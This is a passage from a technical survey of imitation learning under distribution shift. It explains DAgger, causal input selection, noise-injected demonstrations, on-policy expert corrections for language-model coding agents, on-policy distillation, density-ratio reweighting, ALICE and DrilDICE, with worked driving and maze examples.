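| Ignore the compass, copy the expert's proportions | 56% → 56% | 0.750 → 0.583 |

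Every combination of goal and compass reading occurs in the recordings, and the frequency of each reading changes only moderately. The compass indicates the exposed route in 58% of episodes, up from 42%. The expert's action for a given reading changes more. When the compass indicates the exposed route, the probability that the expert takes it falls from 3/5 to 1/7. When the compass indicates the sheltered route, the probability that the expert takes that route falls from 6/7 to 2/5. After the change, the expert is more likely to take the opposite route to the one indicated, whichever reading the compass gives.

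The constant score of 0.750 is partly luck, because the expert's more common route happened to be the safe one. If the expert had taken the exposed route two-thirds of the time, a policy that always took the more common route would have scored only 0.25 in the new wind, and the compass-follower 0.60. Agreement with the expert is a fairer measure of imitation. In that version, agreement still falls from 75% to 25% for the compass-follower and stays at 67% for the policy that ignores the compass. The policy that copies the expert's proportions also matches the expert's success rate, however often the wind blows.

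### Why reweighting the observations changes nothing

Tagor and colleagues prove that weighting the observations, by the density ratio or in any other way, does not change the cloned policy in their example.

Write o for an observation, here the goal's side and the compass reading, and let C(π, o) be the probability, in the recordings, that the expert's action differs from the action policy π picks for o. The cloned policy π̂ picks the expert's most common action for each observation. So for every policy π and every observation o,

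C(π̂, o) ≤ C(π, o).

Give each observation any weight w(o) that is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by w(o) and adding over observations preserves the inequality:

sum of w(o) × C(π̂, o) ≤ sum of w(o) × C(π, o).

So π̂ has the lowest weighted error for any weights. It also has the lowest worst-case error if an adversary picks the weights from some set after seeing the policy. Any weights the adversary picks give π at least as much error as π̂, so the worst case for π̂ can't exceed the worst case for π. Subtracting a penalty that depends only on the weights doesn't affect this argument. The result therefore covers several robust reweighting methods as well as ordinary cloning.

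In the example, following the compass has an error of 2/5 when it indicates the exposed route and 1/7 when it indicates the sheltered one. Doing the opposite would raise these errors to 3/5 and 6/7, respectively. Changing the weights only changes how much each reading counts towards the total, so π̂ has a lower total error than any other policy as long as both readings have some weight.

The proof requires that every observation occur in the recordings and that the policy class be able to choose the best action for each observation separately. The weights can matter if the class is misspecified, as in Shimodaira's straight-line example, or if data are limited. But in both this example and the camera example, the bias would remain no matter how much data the learner had.

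The proof doesn't cover weights that depend on the action. In the camera example, enough extra weight on "steer back" would make the learner steer even when the car looks centred. This policy disagrees with the expert on 89% of the states the expert visits, but on only 7.4% of the states it visits itself. It still drives badly, because the car would be outside the centre 93% of the time. But its on-policy error is much lower than that of the policy that went straight, even though that policy had a held-out error of 2.2%.

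### Choosing the inputs

If the problem comes from a misleading input, leaving it out may help. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a criterion for deciding when this works over a sequence of actions. In one of their examples, a driver hears car horns, but the recordings are only visual. The method starts from a causal diagram showing which variables influence which. For each action, it looks for a set of observed inputs that blocks every connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effects. Selecting inputs this way is a form of *causal adjustment*. The learner then clones the expert using only those inputs.

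At the junction, the expert's action depends on the direction it was facing. The compass reading depends on both that direction and the wind, and the wind also affects the outcome. Direction and wind are generally unrelated, but they become related once the compass reading is known, because a reading that is wrong about the direction reveals wind. Using the compass therefore creates a correlation between the expert's action and the outcome that isn't due to the action's effect, and leaving the compass out removes that correlation.

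This can't help in the camera example, where the learner lacks a useful input. Far drift affects both the expert's action and what happens next, but none of the learner's inputs distinguish it from being at the centre. Removing the image would only make the policy worse.

Tagor and colleagues tested causal adjustment in simulated mazes. In two mazes, a four-legged "ant" robot moves through wind that the learner can't observe, and a compass affected by the wind replaces the robot's true orientation. In the other two, a humanoid robot has tremors that affect a vibration sensor. The wind or tremors change between training and testing. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

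| Maze | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |

Removing the compass greatly improved the ant's performance. The gain was smaller for the humanoid, and the two cloned policies are too close to tell apart in the large maze, given standard errors of 2 to 3 points and an expert that rarely succeeds. Tagor and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to tremors being less disruptive than wind.

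The problem appeared only after the conditions changed, so tests under the original conditions would have missed it. Tagor and colleagues compared versions of three other imitation methods with and without the misleading sensor while the wind still followed its training pattern. The two versions earned almost the same reward, and the one with the sensor sometimes did slightly better.

Adjustment does not stop mistakes from compounding. The adjusted clone achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps, but 71% in the large one, where it takes about 700, and 31% with the humanoid in the medium maze, where runs take over 1,000. In the large ant maze, the clone followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places the recordings did not cover and couldn't recover. Two methods that combined the adjustment with practice in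 the maze did better, reaching 45% and 59% in the large ant maze. So concept shift and covariate shift can affect the same policy, and correcting one does not correct the other.

The results also rely on knowing the causal diagram. Tagor and colleagues designed the disturbances themselves, so they knew exactly which sensor to exclude. The mazes don't fully satisfy the criterion, because the learner can't observe the robot's orientation. The adjusted policies succeeded in the experiments, but the theory doesn't guarantee that success.

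### Using a noisy measurement

Leaving out every input that might mislead the learner can also discard useful information. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers an expert who responds to a hidden condition that the learner can measure only with error. For example, a driver may feel how slippery the road is, while the recordings contain only the car's speed and a wheel-slip signal.

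A policy trained by behavior cloning can fail whether or not it uses the measurement. If it does, it goes wrong when the sensor changes. Otherwise, it may still use the visible state as a clue to the hidden condition, and the relationship between the two can change. Suppose 60% of the road is icy, but drivers slow down on ice, so only 10% of fast-moving cars are on it. If the expert brakes early on ice, a policy that sees only speed will learn not to brake early when moving fast. Once speed no longer depends on the ice, that policy is wrong 60% of the time at high speed.

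Bo and Ghassami propose instead that the policy take the action the expert would most often take if someone set the visible state without changing the hidden condition. At high speed, that means averaging over all roads, 60% of which are icy, so the policy should brake early.

The recordings don't show which roads are icy, but two imperfect clues can be enough. Suppose cars that moved cautiously a moment ago are more likely to be on ice. Among fast cars, the expert brakes early in 20% of cases if the car had been cautious and 5% if it hadn't. A slip warning lights up in 24% and 13.5% of these cases. Both rates depend on the share of icy roads in the group, so they lie on a straight line: braking rises by 15 points as warnings rise by 10.5. Across all roads the warning lights up 52% of the time. Extending the line to that point gives

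20% + (15/10.5) × (52% − 24%) = 60%.

This method recovers the right answer even if we don't know how accurate the warning is. With more than two hidden conditions, matrix inversion replaces the straight line. The method requires the warning to depend only on the ice, and past caution to affect braking only through the ice and the current speed. The example also extends the line well beyond the two observed points, so small errors in the measured rates would have a large effect on the answer.

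In simulations, cloning with the measurement got worse when the sensor changed, and cloning without it got worse when the relationship between the visible state and the hidden condition changed. The proposed method was stable in both cases. Bo and Ghassami also used hourly records from intensive care units, with vital signs as the visible state and blood lactate level as the hidden condition. Their method had lower error than cloning after the patient population or the measurement changed. But the records contained no treatment decisions, so the researchers generated the expert's actions from their own rule. The experiment therefore does not show whether real clinicians' decisions satisfy the assumptions.

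The target also depends on how common the hidden condition is. If icy roads became much rarer, braking early might no longer be the expert's usual response. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem can be serious even when the condition is missing only from the recordings and the learner will observe it in use. Suppose the recordings show an expert turning left 70% of the time. The expert may turn left in rain and right in dry weather, with rain in 70% of episodes, or do the reverse, with rain in 30%. Both cases produce the same recordings. If the correct turn depends on the weather, a learner that guesses the wrong case will turn the wrong way every time.

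Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise whenever the hidden condition doesn't affect how states follow one another and has at least as many possible values as there are actions. They also show that imitation is still possible if the reward doesn't depend on the hidden condition and every condition met in use also occurred in the recordings. In that case, a policy that reproduces the expert's overall frequencies of states and actions is optimal.

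## What is gained by asking the expert about the learner's own states?

When the learner can observe everything the expert responds to, the old recordings remain correct, but they contain too few of the states the learner visits. The natural remedy is to let the learner act, then ask the expert what to do in the states it reached. Under label shift, reweighting the old recordings would be enough.

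In the driving example, asking about the learner's states gives 15 times as many labels for far drift, the state it handles worst.

### DAgger

The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It has five steps:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy act, and log the states it visits.
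3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies can be bad enough to reach states that no later policy would visit. In step 2, the expert may therefore make each decision with probability β, which falls from round to round. The expert labels every state, regardless of whether the expert or the policy made the decision there.

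Suppose the new labels cut the driving learner's far-drift error from 50% to 5%. Its on-policy error then falls from 18.1% to 2.4%, the same rate the original learner had on the expert's states. But the car still spends 21% of its time in far drift, compared with 2% for the expert. The labels have changed what the learner does in far drift, but the car gets there mainly through mistakes in slight drift, where the learner still errs 5% of the time. Even a perfect response in far drift would only reduce the time spent there to about 20%. Cutting the slight-drift error to 1% as well would reduce that time to 8%.

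DAgger provides labels in proportion to the time the learner spends in each state, regardless of how much harm a mistake there does. The learner makes 114 of its 1,000 decisions in slight drift, hardly more than the expert's 89.

### The reduction to online learning

Each new policy visits somewhat different states, so the training data are always one policy behind. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating the problem as *online learning*, a game in which an algorithm picks a policy in each round and only then finds out how that round scores policies. In round i, the loss of any policy π is

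ℓᵢ(π) = the error rate of π on the states that policy πᵢ visits.

The algorithm's *regret* after N rounds, γ, is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Write ε_N for the latter, the lowest error rate that any one policy in the class could have had on the states from all N rounds. Then

average of ℓᵢ(πᵢ) over the N rounds = ε_N + γ.

The left side is the average on-policy error of the N policies, because ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error of πᵢ on the states it visits. At least one policy does no worse than this average, so its on-policy error is at most ε_N + γ.

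Training on the whole collection amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best in all the rounds so far. If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, the regret of this strategy shrinks roughly as 1/N. Combining this with the earlier bound, in which u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost, gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

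after roughly uT rounds. With u = 1, T = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the middle term is 0.1, whereas the classical bound for a cloned policy with that held-out error allows 10.

The theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round, and the version for limited data needs more rounds. Neural networks don't generally have strongly convex losses, so for them the result is more of a motivation than a guarantee. ε_N may be larger than the held-out error of a cloned policy, because it also counts errors in states that arise only after mistakes, and these states can be harder to learn.

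### When a mistake can't be undone

Ross and colleagues point out that training on the learner's states may bring no improvement over cloning when u is as large as the horizon. Janson's three-state problem shows why, if we change it so that no action leads out of the bad state. The cloned learner still goes to the bad state in one episode out of ten. With DAgger it learns to agree with the expert there, so the expected number of disagreements per episode falls from 10 to 0.1. But it still can't leave the bad state, so it loses an average of 9.9 in reward per episode, as before.

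Here a mistake at the start adds 99 to the total loss, so uTε′ is 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, and the bound is exact. The learner can improve only by making fewer mistakes at the start, and the expert's own recordings already cover that state.

The regret guarantee can also hold while the learner settles on a bad policy. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) construct a small tree with three decisions per episode and a learner that must either always go left or always go right. The expert goes left first, then left twice more if it is on the left side of the tree, or right twice if chance has diverted it to the right side.

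If most of the first few recordings happen to include the diversion, the first policy always goes right. Every later round adds the labels "left, right, right", so "right" stays in the majority and the policy never changes. It disagrees with the expert on one decision in three. Always going left would be wrong on two decisions in three on the same states, so the learner has no regret. But a policy that always went left would visit different states and be wrong on at most one decision in six. Cloning from enough expert recordings would find that policy.

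The example depends on a very limited policy class, since a learner that could go left first and right afterwards would escape. A bad start also becomes unlikely with more initial recordings.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, using simple linear models. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game on a track that floats in space, the cloned policy kept falling off even when trained on more laps by a human player, a result Bagnell also reports. DAgger collected about 1,000 labeled images per round, from one lap. Its policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes several policies at random, the car still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

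The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do when Mario was right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too at first, but the expert then labeled those positions, and later policies learned to get free. The best of them covered about 70% of an average stage. In that version, the expert still made some of the decisions in early rounds, which may have kept the data from filling up with near-identical images of a stuck Mario.

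The handwriting model read words letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for one trained with the correct previous letter and 85.5% for one trained with DAgger. DAgger's gain was small, probably because earlier guesses affect only a small part of the input.

These results are old, and the advantage may be smaller for more flexible models. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with ordinary cloning on 100 random grid worlds, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal and avoid penalty squares. DAgger did better with a linear model, but with deep decision trees the two methods learned equally fast, even when 30% of the labels were random. This fits the idea that a realizable expert is easier to imitate. However, the robot moved in an unintended direction 16% of the time, so the expert's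 recordings must have contained many recoveries, far more than a careful driver would provide on a quiet road.

### Labels that people find hard to give

A planning program can label any state, but a person may struggle to say what they would do in a situation they are not controlling. In a pilot study by Laskey and colleagues, ten students taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller, then tried two ways of adding training data, in varying order. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, DAgger, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marked the correct movements with a mouse. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time after training on demonstrations alone and 40% after DAgger.

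Five participants also steered the robot and then tried to reproduce their own movements in the labeling interface. The correlation between their steering and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement. The same person therefore gave different answers for the same state depending on how the researchers asked, so the remedy for covariate shift had, in effect, introduced a concept shift.

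Inconsistent labels may be only part of the explanation. The robot's attempts often led to places where it had to back up or turn sharply, which rarely happened in the demonstrations, and the policies trained with DAgger fitted their own data less well. The study can't separate the effect of these maneuvers from that of inconsistent labels.

Letting the person steer while the learner keeps some control also causes problems. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that a driver whose commands take effect only some of the time experiences something like a steering delay and may start to overcorrect. In their method, the learner drives until the person sees it entering an unsafe situation. The person then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the actions during these recoveries become training data.

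Kelly and colleagues compared human takeover with DAgger and further cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. They started from a policy cloned on 10,000 labels and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human takeover reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. They hypothesize that the apparent delay had made the labels worse.

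In the driving example, suppose a person takes over in far drift and hands back control in the centre. The original learner drives for about 147 decisions between takeovers, and each recovery takes about 38, so the person makes roughly one decision in five. Each recovery gives about 28 labels for far drift and 10 for slight drift. The mistake that led to the takeover gets no label, although the labels for slight drift on the way back should make that mistake less likely. The method also requires someone who can react in time, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out some uses.

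### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another approach makes the expert visit the learner's states, so that the learner never has to act during training. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) randomly disturbs the expert's actions during the demonstration. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, and the data record the action the expert intended in each state.

The noise should resemble the mistakes of the final policy, which doesn't exist yet. DART therefore trains a policy on some initial demonstrations, measures how it differs from the expert, and sets the noise for the next demonstrations to match. When there are only a few possible actions, the noise rate is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert. With continuous controls, the noise matches the typical size of the errors and how they correlate across controls. An engineer can also scale up the noise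 if the final policy is likely to do worse than its measured error on the demonstrations suggests.

The original driving learner has a held-out error of 2.4%. If 2.4% of the expert's actions go wrong at random, the car spends about 60% of its time in the centre, 21% in slight drift and 19% in far drift. That gives more than eight times as many far-drift labels as ordinary recordings do, and the density ratio for far drift falls from 15.3 to 1.8. Collecting these labels doesn't require the learner to drive, though it makes the drive unpleasant for the expert.

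Four people used DART to teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without noise. The policies succeeded in 49% of trials with ordinary cloning, 79% with moderate noise and 72% with twice as much noise, which may have been too much for the people to handle. In four simulated walking and running tasks, where a program served as the expert, DART did as well as DAgger. During data collection on the most complex task, a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while DAgger's policies earned over 80% less than the expert. Policies trained with noise that was not matched to the learner's errors did poorly.

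Laskey and colleagues also prove that noise keeps an upper bound on the covariate shift finite when it would otherwise be infinite. They expect no benefit if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns, issuing a command and reading the result in each one. Its input is the whole history so far, including everything it has written, so even a harmless difference from the expert's approach takes it to states that the expert never saw.

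*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. The expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the two students were smaller open models trained on the expert's runs. Each model attempted each of ten problems 50 times. A separate model converted the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers calculated the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The distance between different samples of the expert's runs stayed very low.

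The measured distance is direct evidence that the inputs change. The expert is a fixed model, so its action probabilities for a given history don't depend on who produced that history. Together, these fit the definition of covariate shift. But the distance may partly reflect differences in writing style, and it doesn't show how many of the students' mistakes this change caused.

Lauffer and colleagues obtained labels for the students' histories by letting the student start a run and switching to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. They call the result an on-policy expert correction. They do not tell the expert that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one run, the student reread the same few files for 29 turns without finding the bug before the expert took over and fixed it.

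They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, a check that DAgger's single-step labels would not allow. They also removed runs with long repetitive stretches and trained only on the expert's turns. The table shows how many of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified the larger, 32-billion-parameter student then solved. The student started the "mixed" runs and the expert finished them.

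| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 mixed and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 mixed and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, training on the student's turns too | 31.8% |
| The same, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Training on the smaller combination beat training on 3,000 expert runs with about a third less data, but only by 15 problems out of 500, which could be chance. Training on the student's turns had a clearer effect, removing nearly all of the gain. Those turns contain the student's own actions, and treating them as expert labels teaches the student to repeat its mistakes, including those from runs that eventually succeed. Training on these turns did not affect a smaller student, with 7 billion parameters, on another set of problems, SWE-bench Lite. But that student did worse than with no extra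 training when the repetitive runs stayed in the data.

Later handovers gave slightly better results, as one would expect if the drift grows, but these differences are also small enough to be noise. With equal amounts of data, the student solved 31.0% of problems after training on handovers at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30.

Among the failed runs that never submitted a solution, another language model judged that 50% were stuck in a loop after training on expert runs alone, and 52% to 54% after training that included mixed runs. This doesn't fit so well with the expectation that labels from the student's own states should be especially helpful for getting out of loops, as they were for Mario.

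Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee. The states after the handover come from the expert's behavior, and the student's opening turns become outdated as it learns. They suggest collecting new mixed runs in several rounds.

### On-policy distillation

An expert that is a language model can also label the student's text without taking over the writing. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a response, and the expert (usually called the teacher) calculates the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is close to DAgger with the learner always in control, except that the labels are probabilities and each update uses text from the current student.

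*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) traces the motivation for having the teacher label the student's own text to Ross and colleagues. A student that trains on the teacher's text learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. *SWE-OPD* (2026) applies the method to coding agents, whose histories can exceed 128,000 tokens. The teacher sees the same issue description, earlier responses and tool outputs as the student, so its labels don't rely on hidden information. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it at an earlier stage of training. The student continues passages from a text collection, and the teacher scores up to 512 tokens of each continuation.

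According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version looks only at the token y that the student actually chose. Its score is

log p_teacher(y) − log p_student(y).

If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 90%, the score is +0.6. Other versions compare the two models on the student's most likely tokens, which takes more computation but gives more information per position. Averaged over the student's choices, the score is minus the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that minimizing this measure encourages the student to concentrate on the tokens the teacher rates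 most likely.

*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* calls the token-by-token approach myopic because it treats each position separately. If the probabilities are the same, a token that commits the student to a hopeless method counts no more than an unusual choice of word. This is the problem of u again, since matching the teacher at each step ignores what a mistake leads to. The alternative is to judge each token by the later scores as well, which turns the task into reinforcement learning.

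Another weakness is that the usual loss suppresses updates for tokens about which the student is very confident, as *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows. When the student gives a token probability p, the correction to the model's internal score for that token is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the teacher would give the token 10%. If the student gave it 50%, the correction is −1.6 × 0.5 = −0.8, where −1.6 is the natural log of 0.1/0.5. If the student gave it 99%, the disagreement is greater, but the correction is −2.3 × 0.01 = −0.023, about 35 times weaker. The student is therefore slowest to correct its most confident mistakes. Cao and colleagues instead match the two probabilities for the chosen token directly, which avoids this extra suppression.

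It is hard to tell how much of the benefit of on-policy distillation comes from the student's states, because the method also replaces the single answers in the teacher's text with the teacher's probabilities, which are richer labels. A fair test would give the student the teacher's probabilities in both cases and vary only whether the teacher or the student wrote the text.

The theory also assumes that the expert is right in every state, but in practice the teacher is a trained model that may find a weaker model's half-finished mistakes unfamiliar. Lauffer and colleagues collected runs that a student model started and Claude was meant to finish. Claude had already solved the first 2,308 problems on its own, but only 62% of attempts succeeded when the student started the run. Some of the failures may have been bad luck, and in others the student may have submitted its own answer before the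 handover. The rest suggest that the expert can't always rescue a run from where the student left it.

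## What can be done without new expert labels?

The expert is not always available to label the states the learner reaches, and people's labels for such states can be unreliable. Under covariate shift, though, the labels in the old recordings are still correct. The oldest remedy, which Shimodaira analysed, is to change how much each recorded example counts.

### Weighting by the density ratio

In the driving example, the density ratio is about 0.61 for the centre, 1.29 for slight drift and 15.3 for far drift. Weighting each recorded decision by the ratio for its state gives the recordings the learner's mix of states:

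weighted error = sum over s of d_expert(s) × [d_learner(s)/d_expert(s)] × e(s) = on-policy error.

The expert's recordings then give the correct figure of 18.1% instead of 2.4%. Weights based on the action can't do this, because they treat the two drift states alike.

The weights are less useful for training than for measurement. Storkey argued that they don't change the solution if the expert is realizable and data are ample, because a policy with no error in any state also has no weighted error. They also don't change which policies have the best training score if the network can fit every recorded decision exactly. Weighted training can therefore help only when the model is too simple or has too few examples.

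No weighting can help in states the expert never visits, such as the bad state in Janson's three-state problem.

Large weights also make the results depend on very few examples. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. With the weights above, 1,000 recorded decisions are equivalent to only about 176 unweighted ones. Even that figure is too high, because decisions in far drift come in runs. The expert takes 25 decisions on average to leave far drift, and about four in ten recordings of 1,000 decisions that start in the centre never reach it. For the more careful expert described earlier, whose largest density ratio is about 1,330, the effective sample size for 1,000 decisions is two or three.

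Spencer and colleagues suggest damping the weights by raising each one to a power α between 0 and 1, which they choose by validation. With α = 0.5, the weights in the driving example become 0.78, 1.13 and 3.9, and 1,000 weighted decisions are as informative as about 780 unweighted ones. But the weighted error is then only 6.3%, so damping removes most of the correction as well as most of the noise.

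The last obstacle is that the weights depend on the policy that training is supposed to produce. Suppose the learner's model can get only two of the three driving states right. Trained on the unweighted recordings, it errs in far drift, the rarest state, and eventually gets stuck there, so its on-policy error is 100%. Now suppose an engineer repeatedly recomputes the weights and retrains the model.

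| Round | State the policy gets wrong | Centre | Slight drift | Far drift | On-policy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Far drift | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Slight drift | 0% | 3.8% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | Centre | 7.4% | 74.1% | 18.5% | 7.4% |

In round 2, all the weight is on far drift, so the model is indifferent between the other two states, and the table assumes that it gives up slight drift. The centre then has no weight, so the model gives it up in round 3. After that nothing changes, because the centre is now the state the policy visits least. The procedure has passed over a policy with half the error rate. (Neither policy drives well, and the one from round 2 never returns to the centre.)

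### ALICE

Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of algorithms that uses a simulator to deal with the circularity. The simulator shows which states the learner visits when it drives, and the labels still come only from the old recordings.

In the simplest version, the learner trains a separate policy for each decision in the episode. The states it reaches at decision 10 depend only on its first nine policies, so once those are fixed, the weights for the tenth are fixed too. This is impractical for long episodes, so a more practical version trains a single policy in rounds, as DAgger does. In each round, the learner runs the current policy in the simulator, computes the loss and adds it to the losses from earlier rounds. At the end, it keeps the policy that did best in validation, which in the table above could be the one from round 2.

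ALICE can use any of three losses. The first is the density-weighted error. If training brings this below ε, and γ is the error in the estimated density ratios, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε + γ),

where u is again the most that one mistake can add to the total cost. The paper defines γ as an average signed difference, but it has to be the average size of the error. Otherwise a weight of 1 for every state would count as a perfect estimate, since the true ratios average to 1 over the expert's states.

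This bound omits the factor C, the largest density ratio, which appears in the bound for plain cloning, TCuε. However, its ε is the weighted error, which can be up to C times the unweighted error. For the original driving learner, the weighted error is 18.1% and the unweighted error is 2.4%. ALICE improves on cloning only if the model class contains a policy with a lower weighted error than the cloned policy and training finds it.

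The second loss comes from an earlier algorithm, FAIL, and compares the states that actions lead to rather than the actions. An adversary looks for the function of the next state whose average differs most between the learner and the expert, and the learner tries to reduce that difference. The loss needs no density ratio, but its guarantee requires *one-step recoverability*, meaning that from any mix of states, some policy can bring the next mix close to the expert's. The driving example does not meet this condition, because even a correct action gets the car out of far drift only 4% of the time. When the condition holds, the extra cost is at most 2T(ε + ε_B), where ε is now the remaining difference and ε_B measures how well the adversary's functions can represent the expert's future costs.

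The third loss weights the next-state comparison by the density ratio. Its bound on the extra cost is T(ε + uγ), so u multiplies only the error in the ratios. The loss still depends on recoverability, because ε can't be small without it.

Instead of new labels, ALICE needs an accurate simulator and an expert who has already visited every state the learner will reach. Asking the expert for new labels remains more powerful. Spencer and colleagues describe an example in which recovery takes at least k decisions, and the loss can grow as T²ε for both cloning and ALICE but only as kTε for DAgger.

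Their paper reports no experiments with ALICE and supports its advantage over cloning only with theory. ALICE starts from the cloned policy, which already did so well on the standard benchmarks that it left no room for improvement. They call for benchmarks in which the learner's model class differs from the expert's but the expert covers enough states. They advise against making tasks harder simply by hiding information, since that can make them unsolvable even for DAgger.

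### Demonstrations from a skewed set of states

The recordings may also misrepresent how often the expert visits each state. Suppose a faulty sensor in the driving example records far drift only a tenth as often as it should. Far drift then makes up 0.2% of the recordings instead of 2.2%, although every recorded action is still the expert's. This is also covariate shift, but it arises before the learner acts, so it would exist even if the learner drove perfectly.

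Such a skew can make even the classical T²ε bound misleading. In Janson's problem with T = 100, the learner goes wrong at the start of one episode in ten. One in 100 of the expert's states is a start state, so the held-out error is 0.1% and the bound correctly allows 10 disagreements per episode. If only one in 10,000 recorded states is a start state, the measured error is 0.001% and the formula gives 0.1 disagreements per episode. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar problem to motivate its method, DrilDICE.

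DrilDICE trains the policy against an adversary that chooses the mix of states. If the adversary could choose any mix, it would put all the weight on the policy's worst state. DrilDICE therefore penalizes mixes far from the recorded one and imposes a *flow constraint*, which requires each state's share to match what flows into it from the starting states and from other states, as it does for any real policy. In the driving example, this rules out a mix with plenty of far drift but no slight drift, because a car that starts in the centre has to pass through slight drift first. The method alternates between finding the worst allowed weights for the current policy and retraining the policy with those weights.

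If the recordings contain only the expert's actions, only the expert's own mix satisfies the constraint exactly. The adversary can choose among mixes only because the method enforces the constraint approximately. For the faulty sensor, the target would therefore be to restore far drift to 2.2% of the data, not to the 34% that the learner encounters.

Seo and colleagues first tested DrilDICE in a grid world with four rooms. They gave the learner a limited linear model, because a learner with a separate rule for each cell could get every cell right. In one test, they raised a rarely visited room's share of the recordings from 9% to 40%.

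| Method | Average score | Worst quarter of episodes | Disagreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 88.5 | 55.3 | 13.9% |
| Adversary without the flow constraint | 88.7 | 55.9 | 13.7% |
| Flow constraint, most favorable weights | 94.2 | 76.8 | 9.6% |
| DrilDICE | 95.0 | 80.2 | 8.5% |

A score of 100 matches the expert. The third method keeps the flow constraint but chooses the weights most favorable to the policy. It did almost as well as DrilDICE, which suggests that most of the gain came from the constraint and little from guarding against the worst case. It was also close in the other seven tests, scoring 0.06 to 1.2 points below DrilDICE.

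The worst-case weights mattered more on three simulated walking and running tasks. When Seo and colleagues changed the proportions of different states or actions, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 settings in their table. On the Walker2d task, for example, with recordings split equally between common and unusual states, it scored 73.7, compared with 22.9 for cloning and 8.1 for the most favorable weights. But the result depends on how the method measures distance from the recorded mix, and with a different standard measure DrilDICE scored only 30.5 in that setting.

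When the data were skewed toward certain parts of episodes, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 11 of 12 settings. But on the HalfCheetah task, every method, including DrilDICE, scored below 6 when the samples came mainly from the middle or end of episodes, presumably because too few examples showed how to start running.

DrilDICE uses recorded transitions instead of new labels. It assumes that the recordings include all the states the expert visits, even if in the wrong proportions. A policy trained on the data with the proportions corrected can still drift when it acts.

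### Learning from another driver's mistakes

A careless driver's recordings may show that, from far drift, steering back sometimes leads to slight drift, while going straight never does. A learner that also knows which states the expert usually occupies can conclude that it should steer back, even though the recordings can't show what the expert would do in far drift.

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, turn this idea into a method called MILO. It starts with a small set of expert decisions and a large set of recordings from a worse policy, which show the state before and after each action. It then works in three steps:

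1. Learn a model of the dynamics from the large set.
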